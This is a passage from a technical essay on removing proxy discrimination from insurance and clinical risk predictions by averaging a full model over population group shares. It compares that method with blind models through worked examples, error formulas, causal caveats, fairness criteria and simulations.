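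Among methods that give every person the same weight, though, the population share is the most accurate when Δ is constant. A fixed weight w on group B adds [π(1 − π) + (w − π)²]Δ² to the mean squared error, which is smallest at w = π. Using a national share of 10% would raise this added error from 16 to 17, and equal weights would raise it to 25. If Δ varies with x, the most accurate fixed weight is E[pΔ²]/E[Δ²], an average of p that gives more weight to people for whom the label matters more.

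### Who gets the wrong predictions

The error for each person is (a − π)Δ, so substitution is too low by (1 − π)Δ for a member of B (a = 1) and too high by πΔ for a member of A (a = 0). If B is 20% of the population and Δ is 10 points, the prediction is 8 points too low for members of B and 2 points too high for members of A. The smaller group always has the larger error per person, because the average lies closer to the larger group's prediction.

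The two errors cancel in the total because 200 people at 8 points balance 800 people at 2. The squared errors add up instead, and B accounts for a fraction 1 − π of their sum. Here B is one-fifth of the people but contributes 12.8 of the 16 squared points.

This makes overall accuracy a poor guide to the errors in a small group. If B were only 1% of the population, substitution would raise the mean squared error by just under 1 squared point, but the prediction for each member of B would be 9.9 points too low.

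Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a general limit of this kind. They define a group's calibration gap as the average distance between a member's score and the actual outcome rate among members with that score. For squared error, the gap is at most 2√(e/s), where e is the extra error compared with the full model and s is the group's share of the population. A group of 1% could therefore have a gap of almost 20 points with the same small increase in overall error. Substitution reaches only about half this limit, but the limit applies to any score, including the blind model's.

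The blind model spreads its errors differently. A member of B gets a prediction that is too low by (1 − p)Δ, so the error depends on how common B is among people with the same features. To average this over the group when Δ is constant, define

R² = Var(p) / (π(1 − π)),

which measures how well x reveals the label. It is 0 when x says nothing about the group and 1 when x identifies it exactly. The average of p among members of B is E[p²]/π, or π + (1 − π)R². The blind model's average error for B is therefore (1 − π)Δ(1 − R²), and a similar step gives πΔ(1 − R²) for A. Both are substitution's errors multiplied by 1 − R². In the example R² is one-third, so B's average error falls from 8 points to 5.3 and A's from 2 to 1.3.

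Those averages hide some people for whom substitution is the more accurate method:

| People | Number | True risk | Blind model's error | Substitution's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in N | 100 | 20% | +6 | +2 |
| B in N | 150 | 30% | −4 | −8 |
| A in S | 700 | 10% | +0.7 | +2 |
| B in S | 50 | 20% | −9.3 | −8 |

The 100 members of A in N and the 50 members of B in S do better under substitution because their district suggests the wrong group. The other 850 people do worse because substitution ignores their district, which suggests the right group.

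When the group effect varies, the average error for B under substitution becomes (1 − π) times the average of Δ among B's members. This average error can be misleadingly small. If belonging to B raises the risk for the young and lowers it for the old, the average can be zero even when every member's error is large. Hansen and colleagues make the same point about premiums, where positive and negative deviations can cancel within each protected group while individual prices stay far from the risk.

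### The gap between the groups' predictions

The full model's average predictions for B and A are 16.25 points apart. Substitution lowers the average for B by 8 points and raises the average for A by 2, which narrows the gap by exactly Δ, to 6.25 points. The remaining gap comes from the districts, because more of B's members live in N. The blind model narrows the gap by (1 − R²)Δ, to 9.6 points. The next section discusses whether a smaller gap is fairer.

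There is a known minimum price for narrowing the gap. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, study predictors that cannot use the group label. They show that removing the gap in average predictions entirely must raise the squared error, relative to the best such predictor, by at least

π(1 − π)G² / R²,

where G is the gap left by that best predictor, which is the blind model. With G at 9.6 points, the minimum is 44.1 squared points. That is as bad as giving everyone the average of 14.5%, and with only two districts there is in fact no other way to bring the gap to zero.

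Removing part of the gap adds much less squared error than removing all of it, because the minimum increase grows with the square of the fraction removed. Substitution removes 35% of the blind model's gap and adds 5.3 squared points of error, which is 12% of the minimum needed to remove the whole gap. When Δ is constant, no other predictor based on district could reduce the gap to 6.25 points with less squared error, because the substituted prediction is then the blind prediction minus Δ(p − π), which has the same form as the optimal correction that Hounzinhin and colleagues derive. This is generally not true if Δ varies with x.

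In a study of software tutors that predict whether a student will answer correctly, Hounzinhin and colleagues also explain why a small average loss of accuracy can matter. In one of their models, removing the gap between two groups of students raised the Brier score by 0.021 on average. Within each group, the added error went in one direction, and the model overestimated the students who were behind. A tutor that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer them less help.

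### When the total is wrong

The true average outcome is the average of μ(x,0) + pΔ, and the average substituted prediction is the average of μ(x,0) + πΔ. Since p averages π over the population, the shortfall is

E[pΔ] − πE[Δ] = Cov(p, Δ).

If Δ is the same for everyone, as in the example, the covariance is zero and the total is right. The blind model's total is always right.

Substitution predicts too few cases when B is concentrated among people for whom the group effect is large. Suppose that belonging to B doubles the risk in both districts, to 40% in N and 20% in S, so the group effect is 20 points in N, where most of B lives, and 10 points in S. The true number of cases is 160. Substitution predicts a risk of 24% in N and 12% in S, for a total of 150 cases. The shortfall equals the covariance, which is one percentage point, or ten cases per thousand people. If B made up a larger share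 of S than of N, substitution would predict too many cases.

The formula also accounts for the missing claims in the smoking example from Lindholm and colleagues. The group effect of being a woman is 0.074 claims among smokers and 0.054 among non-smokers, and women make up a much larger share of smokers than of non-smokers. The covariance is 0.0021 claims per person, which over 589 people gives the whole shortfall of 1.23 claims.

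A total can be correct even when its subtotals are wrong. With constant Δ, substitution predicts 55 cases in N, where 65 occur, and 90 in S, where 80 occur. An insurer could accept these errors if the law required substitution. A health service that used the figures to allocate nurses to districts would send too few to N.

### Decisions at a threshold

Many users care less about the predicted risk than about the decision they base on it. Suppose a clinic acts on anyone whose predicted risk is 25% or more. With the full model, it selects the 150 members of B in N. The blind model predicts 26% for everyone in N, so the clinic selects them all. With substitution, the prediction for N is 22%, so the clinic selects nobody.

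Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) value these decisions in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* by setting the threshold t at the point where the costs and benefits of acting are equal. If acting on one person costs 1 unit and finding a case is worth r units, then t = 1/r. A threshold of 25% implies that finding a case is worth 4 units.

| Prediction | People selected | Cases among them | Net benefit |
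|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| Blind model | 250 | 65 | 10 |
| Population proportions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these terms, substitution can never beat the blind model. Someone who knows only x does best by acting whenever E[Y|x] exceeds the threshold, and the blind model estimates E[Y|x]. The two methods lead to different decisions only if the threshold lies between their predictions, which are 22% and 26% in N and 10.7% and 12% in S. At a threshold of 15%, both select everyone in N and no one in S.

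The loss from any one wrong decision is also limited. A wrong decision about a person with true risk μ loses |μ − t|/t units. A decision is wrong only if the threshold lies between the true risk and the predicted one, so the loss can't exceed the prediction error divided by t. For a member of B, this limit is (1 − π)Δ/t, or 0.32 units in the example. The actual loss is 0.2 units for each of the 150 people missed.

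Coots and colleagues found that this limit matters a good deal in practice. They used survey records from about 18,000 American adults to compare diabetes predictions based on age and body mass index with predictions that also used race and ethnicity. The model without race and ethnicity was badly calibrated. About 2% of the Asian patients whose risk it estimated at 1% had diabetes. Yet at the screening threshold of about 1.5%, the two models gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Patients whose recommendation changed were near the threshold, where the benefit of screening is close to its cost. The average gain per person from using race and ethnicity was 1.5% of the cost of one screening, and 7.7% for Asian patients.

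Many patients can still be missed with that average. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that, for the same kind of prediction, omitting race and ethnicity would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, treats race as one more predictor and argues that omitting it lowers well-being when race would change the best clinical decision. Coots and colleagues accept that there is a loss but think it may be small enough for other considerations, such as patients' trust, to outweigh it.

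These comparisons are between full and blind models. Substituting population proportions would give results similar to the blind model's where the other features reveal little about race, and larger errors on average where they reveal a lot.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish young children. The earlier version used race, and the later one replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. The calculator recommends a catheter sample when the risk reaches 2%. With the later version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation and 7 lost one, while 8 of 180 other children gained one and 35 lost one. The overall catheterization rate hardly changed, and expected utility went from 0.9504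 to 0.9499.

Those last two figures are nearly equal, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The calculation took the chance of infection from the version being evaluated, so a version that underestimated a child's risk would also underestimate the harm of missing the infection. The new predictors also make it impossible to attribute the changed decisions to race alone.

When places are scarce, the threshold depends on how many there are. Coots and colleagues consider a budget that covers only the riskiest half of Americans, which would put the threshold near 6%, far above the point of indifference. The benefit of using race would then be roughly ten times as large for racial minorities.

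In the invented population, a clinic with 150 places would find 45 cases with the full model. Without labels, it would fill the places with randomly chosen residents of N and find 39 on average. The blind model and substitution do equally well here because both rank N above S, and predictions that are too low for everyone in N do no harm when only the ranking matters.

### If the full model is badly estimated

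The discussion so far assumes that μ(x,a) is exactly right. In practice, a developer estimates it from records, and the estimates are worst for rare groups. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of skin cancer detection software, which will probably miss cancers on dark skin if it was developed mainly on images of light skin. They add that the quality of the full model's estimates directly affects the substituted price.

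Substitution shrinks such an error but applies it to everyone. If the full model's figure for B is 5 points too low at every x, and B is 20% of the population, all substituted predictions fall by one point. Predictions for members of B are then 9 points too low instead of 8. Predictions for members of A are 1 point too high instead of 2, so they become more accurate by accident. The predicted total drops by ten cases.

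*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) splits the expected squared error of partial dependence, another name for the same average, into bias (systematic error) and variance (random error). Part of the variance comes from the particular training set used to fit the model, and part from the data used for the averaging. The second part is negligible if the shares come from a census.

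Suppose a developer has 1,000 training records distributed like the invented population and estimates each of the four risks separately. The estimate for the 50 members of B in S has a standard error of 5.7 points. Substitution gives that estimate a weight of only 20%, so the prediction for S has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the blind model. In N the rare group is A, whose 100 records get 80% of the weight, and the prediction has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the blind model. Averaged over the population, estimation adds 4.3 squared points to the squared error of substitution and 2.9 to that of the blind model, which widens the difference between them from 5.3 to 6.7.

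The effect is largest for the full model, at 6.2 squared points. Its advantage over the blind model therefore shrinks as the training set gets smaller, and disappears at about 310 records. Below that size, a developer who cared only about squared error would do better to leave the label out.

Developers often handle thin data with regularization, which shrinks effects that the records support only weakly. This can undo the substitution. If regularization shrinks the group effect to zero, the district effect absorbs it, and the "full" model predicts 26% in N and 10.7% in S for both groups. Averaging over the groups then gives the same predictions as the blind model, so the district still serves as a stand-in for the label.

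Skipping a group wherever it has too few records can also distort the comparison between districts. Suppose the developer uses only A's prediction of 10% in S but keeps the average of 22% in N. The districts' predictions would then differ by 12 points, although living in N rather than S adds only 10 points to anyone's risk. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that a similar shortcut in partial dependence plots, averaging only where the data are dense, can likewise attribute to one feature changes that another caused.

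### Other measures and other populations

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the choice of squared error. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, gives similar results, with substitution's extra loss about 1.5 times the blind model's under both measures. The ranking changes under average absolute distance from the true risk, where substitution is off by 3.2 points, the blind model by 2.1, and assigning everyone to the district's larger group by only 1.5. That assignment is exactly right for 850 people, and absolute distance penalizes its large errors for the other 150 less heavily than squared error does.

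A change of population matters more because it can reverse the comparison between the blind model and substitution. Lindholm and colleagues note that an insurer's portfolio usually differs from the general population, and that the correlation between a feature and the protected attribute may have opposite signs at two insurers. Hansen and colleagues distinguish an insurer's current customers from the prospective customers a regulator may care about, but assume that each type of person has the same risk in both populations.

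Suppose the risks μ(x,a) stay the same but B's share among people with features x changes from p(x) to p′(x). Measured against the best predictor for the new population that uses only x, the extra squared error is the average over that population of

- (p′ − p)²Δ² for the blind model, and
- (p′ − π)²Δ² for substitution.

The method whose weight is closer to the new share is more accurate. If people move until B makes up 20% of both districts, substitution's predictions of 22% and 12% are the best available without labels. The blind model still predicts 26% and 10.7% because it learned the old mix of neighbours, so its mean squared error is now 5.3 squared points higher than substitution's.

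Substitution has its own weakness when B's overall share changes. At a clinic where half the patients belong to B, a weight of 20% still gives predictions 8 points too low for B and 2 points too high for A, but the average prediction is now 3 points too low, and the extra squared error over the full model rises from 16 to 34. Updating the weight to 50% would reduce the extra error to 25 and correct the average.

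## Theory: which kinds of fairness the method secures

Substitution usually predicts less accurately than a blind model and closes only part of the gap between groups, so the case for calling it fair has to rest on how predictions come to differ between people. A group label can affect predictions directly, as an input, or through a proxy effect, in which another feature gains weight because it reveals the label. Substitution is meant to remove both effects, whereas leaving the label out removes only the direct one.

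### How fixed weights remove the proxy effect

The argument starts from the blind model's tendency to partly re-create the missing label. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give an example with an invented lender. Its clerks start from a base interest rate β₀, subtract a term x₁ for the applicant's salary, and subtract a term z for race, which is positive for White applicants and negative for others. They ignore zip code, x₂, which has a correlation of r with race. A model fitted to their decisions with race included recovers their rule, β₀ − x₁ − z. Without race, the fitted model becomes β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, so an applicant's rate now depends on zip code, which no clerk considered. Averaging the full model over race gives β₀ − x₁, because z averages zero, and this is the rule a clerk who didn't discriminate would use.

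Econometricians call this problem omitted-variable bias. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes testing for it by fitting a pricing regression without the protected attribute, adding the attribute, and checking whether the other coefficients change. Features whose coefficients change were acting as proxies for the attribute.

The next claim is that fixed weights break the link. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by comparing two portfolios that differ only in how the groups are spread over the features. Both portfolios have the same risk for each combination of features and group, and the same totals for each group and each set of features. By the paper's definition, a pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in any two such portfolios. To see what this requires, suppose that in the invented population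 of 1,000 people, some members of A and B swap districts until B makes up 20% of each district, and all four risks stay the same.

| | Original population | Groups spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of N | 60% | 20% |
| B's share of S | 6.7% | 20% |
| Blind model, N | 26% | 22% |
| Blind model, S | 10.7% | 12% |
| Substitution, N | 22% | 22% |
| Substitution, S | 12% | 12% |

The refitted blind model's prediction for N falls by four points, even though living in N is no safer than before for members of either group. Substitution gives the same predictions in both cases.

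Two people with equal x therefore receive equal predictions, and x gets no weight for revealing the group. The blind model already has the first property, so substitution adds only the second. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate it with two features an insurer might record. In some countries, a person's native language reveals race but has little bearing on claims, so substitution leaves it with little weight. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises health costs in its own right, and substitution keeps the part of its weight that reflects those costs.

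Removing a proxy effect doesn't always help the group people worry about. If women claimed more than men but smoked less, a blind model would understate the cost of smoking, and substitution would raise smokers' prices. The formula works the same way if "woman" and "man" are swapped, and Lindholm and colleagues state that their notion of discrimination neither reflects nor tries to correct historical or current injustice.

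Definitions of a proxy also differ, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) contrasts several. Under the one it attributes to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because of a causal link between the protected attribute and the outcome. A feature that merely correlates with the attribute may still discriminate indirectly, but it isn't a proxy. Substitution removes the extra weight whether or not the group effect is causal, and whether the correlation reflects society at large or just the customers one insurer has attracted.

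### The causal reading and its limits

Under stronger assumptions, the substituted prediction is also the effect of setting x. Suppose the group label may influence both the district and the outcome, the district may influence the outcome, and nothing else influences both. Observing that someone lives in N is then evidence about the person's group. Moving someone to N by lottery would not be, because the move leaves the person's group as it was. If all 1,000 people moved to N, 20% of the 800 members of A and 30% of the 200 members of B would have the outcome, which makes 220 cases, or 22%. If everyone moved to S, the figure would be 12%. Lindholm and colleagues write this as

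E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σₐ μ(x,a) · P(a),

where "do" marks a feature that someone sets rather than observes. The result also supports a particular choice of weights, since only the population's own shares give the effect of moving that population.

This reading fails if an unmeasured factor affects both district and outcome. Suppose a chronic illness adds 50 percentage points to anyone's risk, and people who have it tend to move to N to be near its hospital. In both groups, 30% of N's residents and 10% of S's have the illness. Without it, the risk is 5% for members of A and 15% for members of B, wherever they live. These figures reproduce the four risks in the original table exactly. For example, members of A in N have an average risk of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%. But the district itself now has no effect on risk, so moving people between districts would leave the number of cases at 145.

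| | District N | District S |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted prediction | 22% | 12% |
| Risk if everyone lived there, no hidden cause | 22% | 12% |
| Risk if everyone lived there, hidden illness | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Records of district, group and outcome are identical in the two cases, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. The group effect can also be wrong. If the illness were more common in B than in A among people in the same district, part of the illness's effect would appear in the model as an effect of belonging to B. Grabowicz and colleagues warn of a related problem when the outcome influences a feature, as when a disease causes weight loss. Comparing people of equal weight can then create an association between group and disease even if neither affects the other.

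Hidden causes are normal in insurance. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a driver's current health and state of mind, which affect accidents but are not observed by any insurer. They therefore treat the causal reading as optional and base their definition on statistical association alone. With the hidden illness, substitution still gives 22% and 12%, and neither figure contains a guess about anyone's group. But a healthy resident of N pays for the neighbours' illness, because the district is still a proxy for health, though no longer for group. A defender of the method can say that it removes inferences about the chosen attribute, but needs the causal assumptions to make the stronger claim that people pay only for what their features cause.

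### Why group differences remain

Substitution doesn't make groups' predictions alike when the groups differ in x. In the invented population, it leaves the 6.25-point gap that comes from the districts. Lindholm and colleagues made this point in their 2022 discussion paper with an example in which the protected attribute has no effect on claims.

The example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D, all following normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are unrelated to each other, but D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. Expected claims equal X₁. The other feature affects only how widely claims scatter around that expectation, with a variance of 1 + X₂². The full, blind and substituted prices are therefore all X₁, and there is no proxy effect to remove. Yet this price fails three common criteria of group fairness:

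- Demographic parity fails because X₁ correlates with D.
- Equalized odds, extended to claim amounts, requires the price to be independent of D among people with equal claims. That fails too, since D still carries information about X₁.
- Predictive parity requires claims to have the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same price. It fails because D reveals X₂, and so reveals how variable a person's claims are.

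The third failure matters less than it seems. Average claims equal the price in every group, so the price is calibrated within groups in the sense used here. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average determines the whole distribution. A price like this one would then satisfy predictive parity, though the other two failures would remain.

Lindholm and colleagues take the example as evidence against the criteria. A second insurer might have customers among whom X₁ and D are unrelated. Under demographic parity, that insurer could charge X₁ but the first could not, although the risks are the same. The first insurer could charge a price based on 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂, which is independent of D because the two correlations cancel, so Lindholm and colleagues are not quite right that it could only charge everybody the same price. But pricing this way would make customers pay according to X₂, which has no bearing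 on their expected claims.

Their 2024 paper argues that proxy discrimination and demographic disparity are separate problems, so solving one need not solve the other. In one of its examples, two features and a protected attribute all correlate positively, and expected claims are 2X₁ − 3D. The best guess of D from the features is (X₁ + X₂)/3, so the blind price is X₁ − X₂. The feature X₂ enters the price only because it helps to predict D, which is a clear proxy effect. Yet the blind price satisfies demographic parity, since X₁ and X₂ correlate equally with D. Substitution gives a price of 2X₁, which removes the proxy effect but creates a disparity.

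In another example from that paper, the women in a health insurance portfolio are 35 years old on average and the men are 45. Claims rise with age, women between 20 and 40 cost 20 units more, and men of any age cost 10 units less. Overall, women cost 12.5 units more than men, but on average they would pay about 3 units less under the blind price and almost 7 less under substitution. Removing the proxy effect more than doubles the difference in average premiums because youth is no longer treated as a sign of being a woman.

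### The case for judging outcomes

Someone who cares about outcomes can accept these examples and still object to the method. A member of B who pays more for living in N may not care whether the district is a proxy or a cause. The features may also reflect past discrimination. If landlords kept members of B out of S for decades, a higher price in N prolongs the effects of that exclusion, and substitution treats the district as a legitimate reason for the higher price.

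*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) offers a partial answer by applying the method in a nested way. The developer first treats the affected feature as an outcome and removes the label's influence on it, then does the same for the final prediction. To do this, the developer must decide which influences are unfair. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to departments that admitted fewer people. The process was judged legal because the choice of department was considered a fair reason for the difference. The developer would have to make a similar judgment about whether a district is more like a chosen department or an imposed disadvantage, since averaging can't settle that.

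Other fairness criteria compare a predictor's error rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue for this approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), saying that it shifts the burden of uncertain classification from the protected group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better features. Substitution does not ensure similar error rates. With a cut-off of 20%, it flags everyone in N, as the blind model does. This catches 82% of the people with the outcome in B and 22% in A, and wrongly flags 72% of those without it in B and 11% in A.

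Legal rules often concern both mechanism and outcome. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* quotes the New York insurance regulator's requirement that insurers identify variables that "cause differences in outcomes for protected classes relative to control groups". The regulator also wants insurers to show that their variables don't act as proxies in ways that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that common definitions of indirect discrimination seem to require both a proxy and an adverse effect on a protected group. Their adjustment may be legally unnecessary where there is no adverse effect.

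Demographic parity also raises a practical problem when labels are missing. A common method of achieving it transforms each group's prices so that all groups have the same price distribution. The transformation differs by group, so the user has to know each customer's group. Lindholm and colleagues object that using group membership in this way brings back direct discrimination.

### When the prediction guides treatment

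The objection to proxy effects is most persuasive when a high prediction burdens the person, for example by raising their premium. But if living in N is evidence of a higher medical risk, for whatever reason, a patient there has an interest in the doctor using that evidence. On this view, calibration within groups matters most, because the doctor will treat the stated risk as the patient's own. Manski's argument for treating race as one more predictor, mentioned in the previous section, also supports this view.

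Substitution fails this standard wherever the group effect is large. The blind model fails it too, though its figure for each district is right on average. Of the methods compared so far, only the full model meets the standard, which is a reason to ask patients for the label instead of looking for a better way to do without it.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make a related argument in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that an organisation should first estimate probabilities as accurately as it can, and then pursue social aims when it decides how to act on them. If it builds those aims into the model, nobody can be sure what the resulting scores mean. A substituted score does have a definite meaning. It is the average risk of people with features x if the groups had their population shares, which is seldom the number a doctor wants.

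### Using the label only in training

Lipton and colleagues mainly criticize methods that use the protected attribute in training but not at prediction, which they call disparate learning processes. They simulated a firm that had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the firm hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. When they trained a classifier to equalize hiring rates without using sex at prediction, it favoured applicants with long hair. Women's hiring rate rose from 26% of men's to 105%, while accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

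A test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme gave a milder version of the same result. The researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to simulate past bias, then trained a classifier under the same kind of constraint. The classifier switched 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled men's.

Substitution fits the formal definition of these methods, since it uses the label in training and returns a prediction that depends only on x. But the harm in both tests comes from requiring equal selection rates, which leads the classifier to use features that reveal sex, and substitution does not impose that requirement. In the hiring example, sex had no effect once experience was known, so the full model would give hair length no weight beyond sampling error, and averaging would not change that.

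A related objection does apply. Lipton and colleagues want a rule to rank people within each group by their probability of the outcome. Substitution does so when the group effect is constant but can fail when it varies. Suppose one set of features carries a risk of 10% for A and 40% for B, and another carries 20% for A and 30% for B. With weights of 80% for A and 20% for B, the predictions are 16% and 22%. Members of B with the first set of features then rank below those with the second, although their risk is higher. The method can also leave some members of a group worse off than a blind model would. If high scores mean high premiums, B's members in S pay premiums based on a risk of 12% instead of 10.7%, because the method ignores the overrepresentation of A, the lower-risk group, in S.

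Lipton and colleagues prefer separate cut-offs for each group, which preserve the ranking within each group and can achieve any chosen balance between groups. Applying them requires knowing a person's group when the decision is made, so they cannot be used when that information is missing.

### Measuring the two problems separately

Since a price can have a proxy effect without a disparity, or the reverse, an auditor needs a measure of each. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, borrow two from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. For a price π(x), their measure of demographic unfairness is

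UF = Var(E[π | a]) / Var(π),

the share of the variation in prices that lies between the groups' averages. Their measure of proxy discrimination, PD, asks how far the price is from the nearest one without a proxy effect. They count as free of proxy effects any price of the form

c + Σₐ vₐ · μ(x,a),

where c and the weights vₐ don't depend on x, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to at most one. This includes substituted prices, flat prices and mixtures of the two. PD is the smallest mean squared distance from π to any such price, divided by the variance of π. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

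In the invented population, a price without a proxy effect can differ by at most ten points between the districts. The blind model's predictions differ by 15.3 points, 5.3 more than that maximum, and the square of 5.3/15.3 is 12%.

| Price | Difference between districts | Difference between groups | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 15.3 points | 9.6 points | 33% | 12% |
| Population proportions | 10 points | 6.25 points | 33% | 0% |
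| Half substituted, half flat | 5 points | 3.1 points | 33% | 0% |
| Twice the substituted difference | 20 points | 12.5 points | 33% | 25% |
| Flat price | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

UF is the same in the first four rows, although the difference between the groups ranges from 3.1 to 12.5 points. UF measures disparity relative to the spread of prices, so shrinking all price differences by the same factor leaves it unchanged. An auditor should also report the difference in points.

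Oddly, PD gives a score of 100% to any price unrelated to expected costs, even one that depends on something like the last digit of the policy number, which reveals nothing about anyone's group. Lindholm and colleagues defend this by arguing that price differences unrelated to cost must be undesirable, but even if they are, they aren't proxy effects.

The auditor doesn't need to know how an insurer set its prices, but does need the full model's prediction for each group, and therefore some labelled records. An insurer can also divide PD among the features to see whether postcode or engine size contributes more. The researchers don't recommend charging the nearest price without a proxy effect, because the weights that define it depend on how groups and features are associated in the portfolio. Charging that price would therefore break the rule in their own earlier definition.

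### Prices insensitive to the protected attribute

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, code the protected attribute as a number and instead define sensitivity as how fast the price changes when that number grows by a small percentage. For each set of features x, they replace the real probabilities behind the price with the closest ones, in relative entropy, that make this rate of change zero. They also require the expected loss at each x to stay the same, so that no set of customers subsidizes another.

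Under this condition, an ordinary prediction, where the price is simply the expected loss, must equal E[Y|x], the blind model's price with its proxy effect intact. The method changes only prices that include something more, such as an extra charge based on the worst 10% of possible losses. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research. They plot their price against one they call discrimination-free, but their printed formula for it uses the weights P(a|x) instead of fixed shares, so the plot doesn't compare their method with substitution.

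An insensitive price doesn't always exist. Miao and Pesenti give the example of a linear model priced at its expected loss, and they warn that the conditions can become too restrictive when there are many protected attributes. The way an attribute is coded can also rule out an insensitive price. In a linear model, the sensitivity of the expected loss is the attribute's coefficient times its average code. Equal weights bring that average to zero if women are coded as −1 and men as 1, but no weights can do so if the codes are 1 and 2. The codes for an attribute such as sex are arbitrary, so it is hard to see why fairness should depend on them.

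When no fully insensitive price exists, or when it would require too large a departure from the real probabilities, the paper proposes a compromise. The method finds the closest insensitive probabilities for each protected attribute separately, then looks for a single set as close as possible to all of them that keeps the expected loss unchanged. In a simulated car insurance portfolio with sex and marital status as the protected attributes, this lowered the total sensitivity from 3.07 to 1.64. A fully insensitive price also existed for that portfolio and lowered the sensitivity to zero, but it required a larger departure from the real probabilities.

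## Simulations where the true risks are known

Real insurance records show who made a claim but not how likely the claim was. Two drivers with risks of 20% and 30% look the same if neither has an accident, so nobody can check one person's predicted risk against the true one. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risks μ(x,a), draws an artificial population, and generates its claims at random from those risks, and can then compare every price with the correct one. The researcher can also separate two kinds of error that are mixed together in real data. One comes from the pricing rule and would remain even if the insurer knew every risk exactly, and the other comes from estimating the risks from a limited number of claims.

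### A health insurer with 100,000 customers

Lindholm and colleagues tested their multi-task network on an artificial health-insurance portfolio of 100,000 policies. Each customer has an age between 15 and 80, a smoking status and a sex. Women make up 45% of the portfolio and smokers 30%. 80% of the smokers are women, so 30% of the non-smokers are women. Age is unrelated to smoking and sex.

A customer's expected number of claims is the sum of three types. General disability claims rise with age and are equally common in both sexes. Claims of another type are about 11% more frequent for smokers and 22% more frequent for women. The remaining type adds 0.22 claims for women aged 20 to 40 and for men aged 60 or over, and practically none for anyone else. Sex therefore matters a good deal among the young and the old, in opposite directions, while smoking matters little at any age. The formulas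 that Lindholm and colleagues give lead to these expected claims at two ages:

| Customer | True risk, woman | True risk, man | Blind price | Population proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, smoker | 0.612 | 0.351 | 0.560 | 0.469 |
| Age 30, non-smoker | 0.592 | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.451 |
| Age 70, smoker | 0.514 | 0.694 | 0.550 | 0.613 |
| Age 70, non-smoker | 0.491 | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.592 |

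The blind price gives women's risk a weight of 80% for smokers and men's risk a weight of 70% for non-smokers. At age 30, smoking therefore appears to add about 0.15 claims, although it adds less than 0.02 for either sex. At age 70, when men cost more, smokers pay less than non-smokers under the blind model, even though smoking raises everybody's risk. Under substitution, smokers pay for about 0.02 more claims than non-smokers at both ages.

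### How much accuracy each rule loses

Lindholm and colleagues measure accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy used earlier to compare sets of weights. Here it measures how far the distribution of claims implied by a price is from the true one. The simulated claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. If the true rate is λ and the price assumes a rate of m, the divergence is

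m − λ − λ · log(m/λ).

The divergence is zero when the price m equals the true rate λ. For small errors it is close to (m − λ)²/(2λ), so it behaves like squared error but penalizes a given error more when the true rate is low. For example, a non-smoking man of 30 has a true rate of 0.335 and a blind price of 0.412, which gives a divergence of 0.0077, or 7.7 thousandths.

Averaged over the portfolio, the divergence from the full model's true prices is 6.32 thousandths for the blind price and 7.89 for the substituted price. The divergence is therefore 25% larger with substitution than with sex left out. The squared-error formulas derived earlier give almost the same figure, about 27%.

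With 100,000 labelled customers, estimation adds little error, and the choice of pricing rule matters far more than the choice of network. An ordinary neural network fitted to all the data, with sex as an input, had an error of 0.22 thousandths, and a boosted-tree model had an error of 0.52. The substituted prices from three fitted networks differed from the true risks by 8.27 to 8.32 thousandths, compared with 7.89 for the exact calculation.

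Substitution gives less accurate prices than the blind model on average, but more accurate ones for the 27% of customers whose smoking status suggests the wrong sex, the men who smoke and the women who don't. The other 73% get less accurate prices. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the young and the old, since at age 50 the sexes differ by only about 0.04 claims.

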